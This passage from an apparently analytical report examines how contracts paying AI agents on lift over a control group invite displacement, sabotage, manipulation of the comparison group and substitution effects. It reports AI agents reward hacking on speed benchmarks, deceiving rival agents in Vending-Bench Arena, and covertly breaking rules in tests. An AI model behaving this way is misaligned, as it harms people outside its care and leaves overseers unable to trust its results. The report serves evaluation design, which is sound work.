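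Exaggeration on this scale also occurs outside eBay. Holtz and Aral cite simulations in which experiments with search algorithms overstated the true effect by more than 100%. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) attributes about a third of the measured effect in a field experiment with Airbnb's fees to interference.

The size of the error depends on which side of the market is in short supply. Johari, Li and Weintraub (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, model a market in which customers rent listings for a while and the listings then become available again. They compare experiments that treat some customers with experiments that treat some listings. An agent that works for buyers corresponds to the customer experiment, and one that works for sellers corresponds to the listing experiment.

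A one-night example with invented numbers shows why scarcity matters. Suppose a buyers' agent serves 50 of 100 travellers and raises the share of those 50 who try to book a room from 40% to 60%. If rooms run short, everyone who tries to book has the same chance of getting one. Separately, suppose a sellers' agent serves 50 of 100 rooms and makes travellers three times as likely to choose each one.

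| Agent works for | Market | Treated success rate | Control success rate | Measured lift | Change in total bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 1,000 rooms for 100 travellers | 60% | 40% | 20 points | +10 |
| Buyers | 20 rooms for 100 travellers | 24% | 16% | 8 points | 0 |
| Sellers | 100 rooms for 20 travellers | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0 |
| Sellers | 100 rooms for 1,000 travellers | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

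(In the last two rows, every traveller wants a room.)

With 1,000 rooms, a treated traveller's booking takes nothing from anyone, and the lift is accurate. With 20 rooms, the agent's clients get 12 instead of ten, and the lift consists entirely of bookings moved from other travellers. For hosts, displacement occurs when travellers are scarce, because a more attractive room fills only if another stays empty. When travellers are plentiful, every room fills whatever the agent does, so the lift is correctly zero. Displacement is therefore worst when the agent's clients compete for something scarce, whether they are travellers short of rooms or hosts short of guests. Jobseekers are like hosts because they sell their labour, and the French losses were largest when employers were scarce. The Airbnb data pointed the same way, though not significantly.

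Companies often tolerate some of this error because they only want to know whether to launch a product. Johari, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Interference Matter?*, observe that researchers have studied the bias closely but have said relatively little about its effect on decisions. An estimate of twice the true effect can still lead to the right decision about a launch, but a contract that pays by the point would overpay the agent. Sometimes the estimate even has the wrong sign. Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues (2023) show that when platforms test a price change on only some items, the experiment can favour a change that would reduce profits.

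### What the agent would choose to work on

Suppose the employment office's agent has time for one more attempt to help a client. It could try to persuade an employer to create a job, which works 2% of the time. Or it could improve the client's application for an existing vacancy, which raises the client's chance of getting the job by five percentage points and lowers someone else's by the same amount. The table uses the earlier contract's terms, with a 20% holdout and $1,000 per job.

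| Attempt | Who loses if it succeeds | Expected pay | Expected jobs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade an employer to create a post | Nobody | $20 | 0.02 |
| Improve an application | Another client | $0 | 0 |
| Improve an application | A random other person on the register | $50 | 0 |
| Improve an application | Someone not on the register | $50 | 0 |
| Improve an application | A control person | $250 | 0 |

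An agent that maximises its pay would work on the application unless it expected the rival to be another client. Creating a job would have to succeed 5% of the time to earn as much as beating a random rival, and 25% of the time to earn as much as beating someone in the control group. The agent will prefer contested vacancies whenever improving an application takes fewer resources per success than creating a job, which will often be true.

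The same preference would carry over to other services. An agent paid on its clients' health could work on getting them the earliest specialist appointments, or on helping them take their medicines correctly. An agent paid on housing could compete for the next cheap flat, or help a client resolve a dispute and stay in the present one. Helping someone take medicine correctly takes nothing from anyone else, but appointments and cheap flats are usually fixed in number for the length of a contract, so other people lose much of what the clients gain.

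An agent that can act quickly has even more reason to pursue contested goods. If it watches for cancelled appointments and claims each one within seconds, people who check once a day will find none. Its clients would do much better than the control group, but the clinic would see the same number of patients.

In the row for people not on the register, the person who loses out belongs to neither group. The control group's average doesn't change, so the lift measures the clients' gain correctly, but the office still pays $50 for an attempt that adds no jobs. Crépon and his colleagues suspected that much of the displacement in France fell on such people, including less educated jobseekers and those with shorter spells of unemployment, but had no data to check this. Similarly, if an agent bargains a client's rent down by $50 a month, the landlord loses that $50, but the lift includes only the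 client's gain.

Transferring a job or an appointment from one person to another can be worthwhile. The job may go to someone who is better at it, or the appointment to someone who needs it more urgently. A government may also reasonably accept some displacement to move the long-term unemployed ahead of people who would soon find work anyway. But these justifications are weak when the loser is in a randomised control group. Chance alone separates the controls from the clients, so on average they have the same needs and abilities. Moving a job from one group to the other therefore doesn't favour the disadvantaged, and it improves the match only if the agent has learned something useful about who suits the job. A measure that scores one for a job and zero for none can't show whether the agent has learned this.

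### Questions for a reviewer

Someone judging a proposed lift contract can learn a good deal about displacement before the agent starts work.

1. Who decides how much of the good there is, and would they supply more if demand rose? A housing office with 300 flats will still have 300 after the agent arrives. An employer with unfilled posts may well hire more people.

2. How scarce is it now? Applicants per vacancy, waiting times and the share of listings that sell out are all useful, and they should cover the contract's whole term, because a market with room for everyone can tighten in a recession.

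3. Whom do the clients compete with? If their rivals are mostly in the control group, displacement will inflate the lift. If the rivals are mostly outsiders, the lift may be accurate, but somebody needs to ask how those outsiders are doing.

4. What share of the people competing will have the agent? A pilot that serves 5% of jobseekers may displace very few, and the same service offered to 80% could leave the rest with little chance.

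5. How many control people would have to lose out to produce the whole expected lift? Multiply the lift by the size of the control group. In the town with 100 vacancies the answer is fewer than seven people, so a handful of displaced applicants could account for all of it. For the employment office's six-point lift, the answer is 120.

6. Which tasks can the agent choose between, and which are cheapest per success? A reviewer can take a sample of placements from a trial run and ask the employers whether they would have filled the post anyway, and with whom. If most of them had a suitable second candidate, the agent was mainly winning contests.

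7. Is the lift largest where the good is scarcest, and does it fade soon after the survey date? Both were true in France. Real help can follow the same pattern, since people may need help most in a bad market, so this is a reason to look at what happened to the controls before paying more.

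## Check for direct harm to the comparison group

Displacement is a by-product of helping clients. An agent can also raise its pay by making the control group worse off without helping anyone, for instance by telling an employer something false about an applicant it doesn't serve. Economists call this sabotage when workers do it to colleagues, and they have long had a theory of it.

### Why relative pay rewards sabotage

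Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that if a firm pays people for beating their colleagues, a worker can get ahead by producing more or by making the others produce less. The gap between the winner's pay and the losers' pay is the reward for either. Narrowing that gap, which economists call wage compression, reduces uncooperative behaviour, so Lazear concluded that some compression is efficient among workers whom the firm compares with one another.

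Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, put this argument into a small model and then tested it. Three workers compete for one prize. Worker *i* chooses an amount of effort eᵢ and of sabotage sᵢ, and produces

yᵢ = eᵢ + εᵢ − (sⱼ + sₖ)

Here εᵢ is luck, drawn uniformly from −60 to +60, and sⱼ and sₖ are the other two workers' sabotage. Effort costs the worker e²/70 and sabotage costs s²/20. The worker with the highest output wins, and Δ is how much more the winner is paid than a loser.

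When all three behave alike, one more unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120, and so does one more unit of sabotage. Either is therefore worth Δ/120. A worker who wants to earn as much as possible adds effort until its marginal cost, 2e/70, equals that amount, and adds sabotage until 2s/20 does. This gives

e = 7Δ/24 and s = Δ/12.

With a pay gap of 96, each worker puts in 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage, loses 16 units to sabotage by the other two, and produces 12 on average. Halving the gap halves all four numbers. At these costs, sabotage destroys four-sevenths of what effort creates. If s units of sabotage cost less than s²/35, sabotage would destroy more than effort created, and the firm would do best to pay everyone the same.

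In the employment office's contract, the rate per point of lift works like Δ, so cutting it would reduce help and harm by the same proportion.

### What people did in the laboratory

Harbring and Irlenbusch recruited 336 students and put them in groups of four, each with one employer and three workers. Each group stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, the employer chose the total wage bill and one of five pay gaps, from zero to 192. The workers then chose their levels of effort and sabotage, at the costs given above.

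Both effort and sabotage rose with the pay gap, though by less than the model predicts. Under the largest gap, each worker put in about 21 more units of effort and eight more of sabotage than under equal pay. Each worker was sabotaged by two others, so the extra sabotage cancelled over three-quarters of the extra effort, and the remaining rise in output was too small to distinguish from chance. When the wage bill was larger, each worker put in about nine more units of effort but no less sabotage, which suggests that a principal can't prevent sabotage just by paying more.

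The researchers also varied the setting. In the basic version, workers chose two numbers, A and B. Another version used the terms "employer" and "employee" and the word "sabotage". A third let everyone in the group send messages that all the others could read.

| Average sabotage per worker | Equal pay | Unequal pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Employment wording, with the word "sabotage" | 2.3 | 9.9 |
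| Neutral wording, with group messages | 1.4 | 8.2 |

Naming the act made the most difference under equal pay, when workers had nothing to gain from the act. Under unequal pay, the drop from 11.0 to 9.9 could be chance. A contract clause that forbids harm to the control group might likewise be weakest when the agent can profit from that harm. Messages worked better, partly because many groups used them to agree on high, equal wages. But their effect disappeared in the last round, when workers no longer had future cooperation to protect.

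Workers can also misreport a rival's output without changing it. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students, eight to a session, spent half an hour printing letters and hand-addressing envelopes. The students then counted one another's envelopes and rated the quality of one from each student's box. A US Postal Service letter carrier also assessed all the envelopes, which gave the researchers an independent measure.

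Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Two other versions added a $25 prize for the top producer. In one, only the supervisor's assessment affected pay, and in the other, pay depended on the average assessment by the supervisor and the seven rivals.

| Envelopes per person, adjusted for quality | Letter carrier's assessment | Other students' assessment |
|---|---|---|
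| Piece rate | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Prize, only the supervisor's assessment counts | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Prize, rivals' assessments count too | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When rivals' assessments counted, students undervalued one another's work by about a fifth. Some marked down quality, which is a matter of judgement, but others misreported the count, and in nine cases a student reported that a rival had finished nothing. Students mainly undercounted rivals who had produced more than they had. Only 60% of students in this version expected an accurate count. Actual output also dropped, which Carpenter and colleagues attribute to the others' expectation that rivals would misreport their work.

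An agent that helps collect the outcomes could distort them in the same way. Suppose the agent reminds its clients to tell the employment office when they find work, but nobody reminds the control group. The office will then record some employed people in the control group as unemployed and pay the agent an extra $4,000 for each of them, even though nobody has lost a job.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce because saboteurs hide what they do. Carpenter and colleagues cite a survey of Australian manufacturers, where workers helped one another less when promotion incentives were strong. They also cite a study of football teams, which attacked more and played dirtier when the reward for winning increased, but scored no more goals overall.

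### How a control group differs from a rival

Unlike a rival, a control group can't retaliate. The students in the 30-round experiment saw everyone's output after each round, so a worker who went too far could expect the others to do the same. Members of a control group can't lower the clients' results, probably don't know one another, and may not know they are being compared with anyone. A jobseeker among them who hears nothing back from an employer will usually blame the job market.

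This ignorance does prevent the kind of loss seen in the students who expected unfair counts and produced less. People who have never heard of the comparison have no reason to give up.

Sabotage was also very easy in the experiments, since a participant only had to choose a number or write down a low rating. An agent paid on lift would have to find some way to affect people it doesn't serve. It would have few ways to do this if it only drafted its clients' applications, but many more if it also advised employers on whom to interview, because the control group needs those employers too.

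### Agents that could slow the reference program

In research on AI agents, the nearest thing to a control group is a reference program. A developer asks an agent to make a program faster and scores the result by dividing the original's running time by the new version's. If the original takes 100 seconds and the new version takes 80, the score is 1.25. If the agent slowed the original to 125 seconds, the score would rise to 1.56, even though the new version still took 80.

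A very small change to the reference can be enough to earn an agent a reward. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that optimise whole applications, recalculates rewards with every reference time 1% longer and the agents' own times unchanged. In a set of 842 runs, 50 correct submissions that had earned nothing would then have earned a reward. No agent had slowed the reference in this exercise, but the result shows why it matters that the verifier fixes and measures the reference.

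Choosing a weak reference inflates the score without any tampering. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a tuned program for a graphics chip ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search had improved on. In a lift contract, whoever decides what service the control group receives therefore has much control over the result.

By 2026, researchers had documented AI agents acting on the systems that score them as well as on the task itself. An agent is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting the measurement instead of doing the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks that they could complete honestly or through shortcuts. On the tasks about making programs faster, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero,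 with OpenAI's o3 at 14.5%. These rates combine several kinds of exploit, so they don't show how often an agent interfered with the reference used for comparison.

Across all the tasks, Thaman found that models took shortcuts more often when the honest route was longer or harder. Even the two Claude models took one in between 1% and 2% of those runs. Better protection of the test environment cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often the models succeeded. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the agents on sale in October 2026.

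Other results are mixed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested whether an agent's speed-ups in isolated tests carried over when researchers used the faster code in real training runs. By this test, one agent had reward-hacked in 39% of 38 cases, though agents found by the paper's own search method did so less often. In those cases the agent failed to deliver a real gain but did not alter the reference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports no significant reward hacking in two case studies, after a review of the agents' code and raw exchanges with the model. Those agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results.

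None of this work involved harm to a person, and an agent that would slow down a reference program might still refuse to make a jobseeker lose an interview. The evidence is more relevant to an agent that could alter the control group's records, since those, like the reference program, are files on a computer.

### Agents with business rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs, several AI agents each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They share customers, buy stock from suppliers, set their own prices and can email one another. Each agent's score is its own profit. Each agent is instructed to run the business profitably, with no mention of deception or collusion.

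*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations, involving 13 models. An AI judge and a check against the simulator's records flagged 12.6% of the emails for false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Every simulation had at least one flagged email.

The flagged emails, 12.6% of the total, are not all evidence that an agent would harm a control group. About a fifth of them concerned collusion, such as a proposal to fix prices. Collusion hurts customers but helps rivals, so an agent paid on the gap between itself and its rivals would have less reason to try it. About two-thirds of the flagged emails, or 8% of all emails, contained a false claim. Many of these may have been mistakes. Most concerned past payments or deliveries, and the judge found no stated intention to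 deceive in any of the 131 false-claim emails that had a readable summary of the agent's reasoning. But the summaries are incomplete, and for 69 emails that had seemed innocent, the reasoning showed that the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something.

Press reports describe more deliberate conduct. According to the technology site Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 directed its competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied having done so. This is the closest case to harming a control group, because the agent raised its rivals' costs without serving customers any better. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. But those truces were part of schemes to coordinate prices, so breaking them may have helped customers.

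The agents in the Arena had less incentive to harm others than a lift contract would create. A rival's loss helped an agent only if it brought in more customers or better terms, whereas under a lift contract the control group's loss itself raises the agent's pay. But the Arena agents' competitors sometimes misled them first, which a control group wouldn't do. Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when the same counterparty had recently sent one. The targets were also other AI agents in a simulation, and it isn't clear that the same models would mislead people to leave them worse off.

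### Agents that break rules to meet a target

Instructing the agent not to harm anyone outside its care may not be enough, though the evidence on whether agents keep to such rules under pressure is partial. Li and colleagues cite tests by Schoen and co-authors (2025) in which OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 covertly broke rules 8.7% and 13.0% of the time. Schoen and co-authors designed these 26 tests to tempt the models, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary work. Thaman saw o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero try to change a task's constraints in order to complete it, especially on the harder versions. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar coordination anyway.

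Even a rate that looks low in a laboratory would matter in a lift contract. If the agent leaves one in a hundred people in the control group without a job they would otherwise have had, it earns another $80,000, a quarter of what it would earn for a true four-point gain among its clients.

Before signing the contract, a principal could test whether a lift payment leads the agent to harm the comparison group. It could run the agent in a simulated job market, once under a flat fee and once under a lift payment, and compare what happens to the simulated jobseekers outside the agent's care. No published test of this kind appears to exist. Finding no harm would be only moderately reassuring, because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a simulation.

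### When the operator also runs the default service

People in the control group still get the default service, which at the employment office means caseworkers and an online job board. If the company that operates the agent also runs the job board, it can lower the control group's results just by failing to maintain the board.

Suppose it costs the company $50,000 a year to remove expired vacancies and fix faults. If the company stops, the control group's employment rate falls by half a percentage point, or ten jobs. The company saves $50,000 and earns an extra $40,000 in lift payments. Sabotage usually takes effort, but here the company only has to stop doing maintenance, which looks like a routine budget decision.

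The extra payment depends on clients no longer needing the board. If they still use it and their employment rate also falls by half a point, the lift doesn't change and the company gains only the saving. Neglecting the board is therefore most profitable when the agent replaces the default service instead of adding to it.

Freezing the board can inflate the lift even if the board never gets worse, because in a city without the agent it might have kept improving. If upgrades had been raising the employment rate by half a point a year, freezing the board at launch would inflate the lift by half a point after one year and a full point after two. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company with one good engineer to spare will tend to assign that engineer to the product that earns more.

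These are deductions from the payment formula, not findings from a documented case. They apply equally to a retailer that buys its AI shopping assistant and its ordinary search box from the same vendor and shows the holdout only the search box.

The two groups can affect each other through shared data even if the company maintains both services properly. Recommendation software learns from what its users do, so if the agent and the job board learn from the same pool of data, each changes what the other recommends. Researchers who test recommender systems call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

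Suppose the job board ranks vacancies by how many people apply for them. The agent submits 20 applications for each of its 8,000 clients, while the 2,000 people in the control group submit five each. The agent then accounts for 160,000 of the 170,000 applications, or 94%, so the ranking that the control group sees mostly reflects the agent's choices. If the agent is good at spotting promising vacancies, the control group benefits and the lift understates the agent's effect. If it applies for almost everything, the ranking becomes useless, the control group does worse and the lift overstates the effect.

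The agent can also benefit from shared data. The control group's applications show which jobs people choose for themselves, and the agent can learn from that. It would lose this information if the office gave the agent to everyone, so its results may be better during the contract than afterwards.

Separating the data doesn't fully restore the right baseline, because in a city without the agent, the job board would learn from 10,000 people all searching for jobs themselves. No arrangement during the contract can reproduce that.

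| What the job board learns from | Effect on the control group | Effect on the measured lift |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's applications | Better or worse recommendations, depending on how the agent applies | Too low or too high |
| Only the control group's applications | Worse recommendations, because the board has a fifth as many people to learn from | Too high |
| Only data from before the launch | Good recommendations at first, which then go out of date | Increasingly too high |

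A small holdout makes separation costlier. With a 1% holdout, the board would have only 100 people to learn from.

### Signs that would reveal each form

The control group's employment rate alone is a poor way to detect harm. If the office compares it with the rate among all 10,000 people who registered the year before, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. The rate would have to fall by about 2.4 points before the office could distinguish the drop from chance, and by then the drop would have added about $190,000 to the agent's pay. The job market may also have changed between the two years. The office can find a problem much earlier by checking the records of what the agent and the default service did.

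| Form of harm | What a reviewer might find | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent damages the prospects of people in the control group | The agent's logs show searches for people it doesn't serve, or messages about them. Control applicants do unusually badly with employers the agent deals with. | Clients may be winning jobs at those employers fairly. |
| The agent misleads employers or others whom the control group relies on | Employers' accounts of what the agent told them don't match the facts. | The agent may have made honest mistakes, which should hurt its own clients about as often. |
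| Someone misreports outcomes | Independent calls to a random sample find more control people in work than the records show, with no such gap among clients. | Clients may have more reason to stay in touch with the office. |
| The default service decays | Repairs take longer, vacancies go out of date or experienced staff move away after the launch. The lift grows while the clients' own employment rate stays flat. | The office may have cut the budget itself. |
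| The default service was weak from the start | The control group gets less help than people got before the launch, or than people get in similar cities. | Demand may have risen everywhere. |
| The two services share data | The job board's recommendations move towards the vacancies the agent applies for, and they change when engineers separate the data. | The agent and the board may both be responding to the same new vacancies. |

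Several of these checks need a record of the default service from before the agent arrived, covering its response times, staffing, fault reports and the age of its listings. The office should collect that record before it signs the contract, because afterwards the only company able to reconstruct it may be one with a reason to make the old service look poor.

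## Check for withheld help, persuasion and lost alternatives

An agent can also widen the welfare gap between its clients and the control group without taking anyone's job or damaging the control group's service. The least visible way is to choose kinds of help that benefit only its clients. People in the control group can't complain about missing a benefit they didn't know they could have had, and the agent's logs will record only good work for its clients.

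### How much a good spillover can hide

A deworming programme in Kenya indicates how large such benefits can be. Intestinal worms spread when infected people leave eggs in soil or water, so a child who takes the drugs infects fewer others for a while. A Dutch charity brought the drugs to 75 rural primary schools in a randomised order, starting with a third of them in 1998, another third in 1999 and the rest in 2001. In *Worms*, Miguel and Kremer (2004) compared infections in early 1999, when only the first third had started.

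Some pupils in treated schools did not take the drugs, often because they were absent on the day. The table shows the share of pupils with a moderate or heavy infection. It excludes girls aged 13 and over, whom the programme mostly did not treat because the drugs might cause birth defects.

| | Took the drugs when their school's turn came | Missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that started in 1998 | 24% | 34% |
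| Schools that had not yet started | 51% | 55% |
| Difference | −27 points | −21 points |

In the treated schools, pupils who took the drugs had an infection rate only ten points lower than classmates who missed them. About four of those points probably had nothing to do with the drugs, since a similar gap existed in the schools still waiting for treatment. That leaves a lift of six points, although the treated pupils' infection rate was 27 points lower than that of similar pupils elsewhere. A provider paid on lift would have earned less than a quarter of the value of its patients' gain, because their classmates gained almost as much.

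These figures are rough because treatment within each school was not random and the researchers tested only 77 untreated pupils in the lower-risk groups. After adjusting for differences between schools and pupils, Miguel and Kremer estimated a benefit of 12 percentage points to untreated classmates and an extra 14 points to treated pupils. On those estimates, the measured lift would be about half of the treated pupils' gain. Among children who entered preschool in 2001 and had never had the drugs, 19% had moderate or heavy hookworm infections at schools without the programme. The rate was seven points lower at schools with the programme, which also suggests a spillover, though the difference was only marginally significant.

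Miguel and Kremer also estimated large benefits for pupils at neighbouring schools. Aiken and co-authors re-analysed the study in 2014, and Hicks, Kremer and Miguel replied that year in *Estimating deworming school participation impacts and externalities in Kenya*. Much of the dispute was about the benefits between schools, and the table above does not depend on them.

Earlier deworming trials had randomised pupils within the same school, and reviewers concluded from them that the case for mass treatment was weak. Miguel and Kremer replied that such trials miss whatever the untreated pupils gain. In one trial, heavy whipworm infections fell by 95% among treated children and by 43% among those who got a placebo, and both groups gained the same amount in body mass index. A contract that paid on the lift in body mass would have paid nothing. (The researchers had selected children with heavy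 infections, some of whom would have improved anyway.)

The provider's pay also depends on when the measurement takes place. The drugs kill nearly all worms of most types at once but give no immunity, so over time treated children catch new infections and their untreated classmates benefit from reduced transmission. The gap between the two groups is therefore widest soon after a dose. A provider that could choose when to treat its patients would earn the most by doing so shortly before the survey, even if another schedule kept more children healthy for longer.

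An agent can exploit this without withholding anything from an identifiable person. Suppose a city pays an agent to reduce serious illness from flu among 8,000 clients, with 2,000 people in the control group. Reminding clients to get vaccinated cuts their rate of serious illness by four points and, because they infect fewer people, cuts the control group's rate by three. Getting sick clients to a doctor quickly cuts their rate by two points and does nothing for anyone else. Vaccination prevents 380 serious cases and produces a lift of one point, while quick treatment prevents 160 and produces a lift of two. The agent therefore earns twice as much for preventing fewer than half as many cases, and a reviewer would see clients getting prompt medical care.

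### Why the score rewards a campaign that doesn't spread

The contest between two marketing firms in Toulis and colleagues puts the same conflict into exact form. As before, a campaign produces purchases at rate λ among the firm's own customers and γλ′ among its rival's, where γ measures the interference. With subscripts for the two firms, the average purchases are

Firm 1's customers: λ₁ + γλ₂′

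Firm 2's customers: λ₂ + γλ₁′

Firm 1's lead is the first line minus the second:

(λ₁ − γλ₁′) − (λ₂ − γλ₂′).

So each firm adds λ − γλ′ to its own lead, but the company running the contest wants the firm with the highest λ + λ′.

With γ at 0.5, two campaigns that do equally well among the firm's own customers compare as follows.

| Campaign (λ, λ′) | Value to the company (λ + λ′) | Contribution to the firm's lead (λ − 0.5λ′) |
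|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 9 | 3 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The firm does better with the second campaign, even if the first costs no more to run. Against a rival whose campaign is (4, 0), with ten test customers per firm, the paper's formula gives the first campaign about a 17% chance of winning and the second about 85%.

A better scoring rule for the same data wouldn't help. If firm 1 runs (5, 4) and firm 2 runs (4, 0), the two groups of customers make 5 and 6 purchases on average, and firm 1 is much better, by 9 to 4. If firm 1 runs (5, 0) and firm 2 runs (6, 0), the averages are again 5 and 6, but firm 2 is better, by 6 to 5. The company can't tell these cases apart because it has only two averages and four unknown rates.

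### A repair, and how an agent could defeat it

Toulis and colleagues get more information by dividing the test customers into two groups and, within each group, randomly assigning some customers to each firm. This produces four test sets instead of two. Each firm still chooses a single campaign, but λ is now the campaign's effect in the firm's home group and λ′ is its effect in the other group. As before, the effect shrinks by the factor γ for customers assigned to the rival.

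| | Firm 1's customers | Firm 2's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (firm 1's home) | λ₁ + γλ₂′ | λ₂′ + γλ₁ |
| Group 2 (firm 2's home) | λ₁′ + γλ₂ | λ₂ + γλ₁′ |

A campaign that spreads from group 1 to group 2 now reaches some of firm 1's own customers there, so firm 1 gets credit for it. Let S₁ be the sum of the two averages for firm 1's customers and S₂ the sum for firm 2's. The company can then recover firm 1's full value:

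λ₁ + λ₁′ = (S₁ − γS₂) / (1 − γ²).

Swapping the subscripts in the formula gives firm 2's value. If firm 1 runs (5, 4) and firm 2 runs (4, 0), firm 1's customers average 5 in group 1 and 6 in group 2, and firm 2's average 2.5 and 6. S₁ is then 11 and S₂ is 8.5, so the formula gives the correct values, 9 and 4. Each firm now maximizes its chance of winning by running the campaign with the highest λ + λ′.

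This works only if the company knows how the interference operates. Toulis and colleagues assume that one firm's effect adds to the other's and that the company knows γ. They acknowledge that both assumptions are strong, and suggest that a company unsure of γ could start with a range of plausible values and update it with the data. In this example the company can choose the right winner without knowing γ, because the difference between the two firms' values is (S₁ − S₂)/(1 − γ), which has the same sign for any γ below one. But a principal who pays by the amount of benefit needs to know γ to calculate the payment.

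The assumption most likely to fail with an AI agent is that the market sets γ and the agent can't change it. An agent that can tell its own clients from other people can put its best material behind a login, or tailor its advice so closely that a client's friends can't use it. If firm 1 kept its campaign from reaching any of firm 2's customers and the company still used a γ of 0.5, the formula would put firm 1's value at 12 instead of 9 and firm 2's at −2 instead of 4.

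A principal who tried to correct an ordinary lift payment would have the same problem. If an agent's help raises clients' employment by six points, and half of that effect usually reaches the control group, the measured lift is three points. The principal could divide by 1 − γ, where γ is the share of the effect that reaches the control group (here 0.5), and pay for six. But an agent that kept all its help from the control group would have a measured lift of six points and be paid for 12. A fixed correction for good spillovers therefore increases the reward for preventing them. To fix this, the principal must either estimate γ from the contract period itself or limit the agent's ability to choose who benefits.

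### What people in the control group feel and report

An experiment can change people in the control group just by letting them know they are in it. In their 1979 textbook *Quasi-Experimentation*, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell described two such reactions. In resentful demoralisation, people who learn that others are getting something better become discouraged and do worse than they would have without the experiment, which widens the measured gap between the groups. In compensatory rivalry, they try to prove they can manage without the treatment, which narrows the gap.

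A well-known example of rivalry comes from an experiment in the early 1970s, in which the American government hired private firms to teach reading and mathematics and paid them according to how much their pupils learned. Gary Saretsky argued that teachers in the comparison classes saw the firms as a threat to their jobs and taught unusually well. He called this the John Henry effect, after the steel driver in American folklore who raced a steam drill. The employment office's caseworkers, who still serve the 2,000 people in the control group, might react similarly if they expect the agent to replace them.

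An ordinary evaluator wants to avoid both reactions, but an agent paid on lift gains from demoralisation and loses from rivalry, so it has an interest in how the control group hears about the experiment. Publicity about how well its clients are doing could discourage people in the control group. The office can also lower the control rate inadvertently. If its letter to the control group promises access to the agent in six months, some people may put off their search until then.

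Even good advice can be influence of this kind. Suppose the agent's company runs a free public website that recommends a one-year course to people struggling to find work. Those who follow the advice may earn more for the rest of their lives, but at six months they are students and the office counts them as out of work. Twenty of them in the control group would add $80,000 to the agent's pay. The agent would have little reason to recommend the same course to its clients, because it earns more if they find jobs early. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the agent's advice to clients with its public advice to similar people.

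The more an outcome depends on what people say about themselves, the easier it is to influence. In Kenya, Miguel and Kremer tested pupils for worms and counted attendance on unannounced visits, partly because school registers there were unreliable. Changing a pupil's mood could not have changed the result of a worm test. Employment data is almost as hard to influence if the office takes it from payroll records, and somewhat easier if the office asks people.

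Life satisfaction is at the other extreme. If clients rate their lives at 6.8 out of ten on average and the control group at 6.5, the lift is 0.3. If one in ten people in the control group then answers a point lower, perhaps after seeing an advertisement showing happy clients, the control average falls to 6.4 and the lift rises by a third, to 0.4. Those people may feel worse, which is a real harm. They may instead be comparing themselves with luckier people when they choose a number, or using the survey to protest at being left out. The office would pay the same amount in each case, and it has no records like payroll to check the answers against.

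A few minutes of written conversation with an AI system can have a lasting effect on what people say they believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Those who discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, believed it about 20% less strongly afterwards on average, and the change was still there two months later. The result doesn't show that an agent could talk strangers into despair, because the model was arguing for the truth with people who had agreed to talk to it.

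An agent paid on lift would need less than that. In the life-satisfaction example, it would only have to move 200 people by one point on the day of the survey. But it would need some way to reach them, and the control group isn't supposed to talk to it. Possible channels include a public chatbot run by the same company, posts in a local jobseekers' forum, advertising, and the survey itself if the agent sends it out or answers questions about it. At the end of the survey, the office could ask both groups what they had heard about the agent and from whom. If people in the control group who had heard a lot about it were much less satisfied than those who had heard nothing, the office would have reason to investigate, although unhappy people may also pay more attention to what they are missing.

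### When other services close

People in a control group often find similar help elsewhere, which shrinks the difference between them and the treated group. This is usually called substitution bias. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, examined it in an American job-training experiment, along with the opposite problem of treated people who leave the programme for something better. They warn that a programme can look ineffective just because its close substitutes are about as good.

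In 2002, a lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants to Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children, would be offered a place. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, worked out where the children went in the first year.

| | Head Start | Another preschool | Home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a place | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Not offered a place | 14% | 32% | 55% |

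About a third of the children who attended Head Start because a lottery offered them a place would otherwise have gone to another preschool, often a publicly funded one. Attending raised these children's first-year test scores by an average of 0.247 standard deviations. Kline and Walters estimate that the gain was large for children who would have stayed at home and small for those who would have gone to another preschool.

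The average combines these two comparisons:

0.247 = 0.34 × (gain over other preschools) + 0.66 × (gain over home care).

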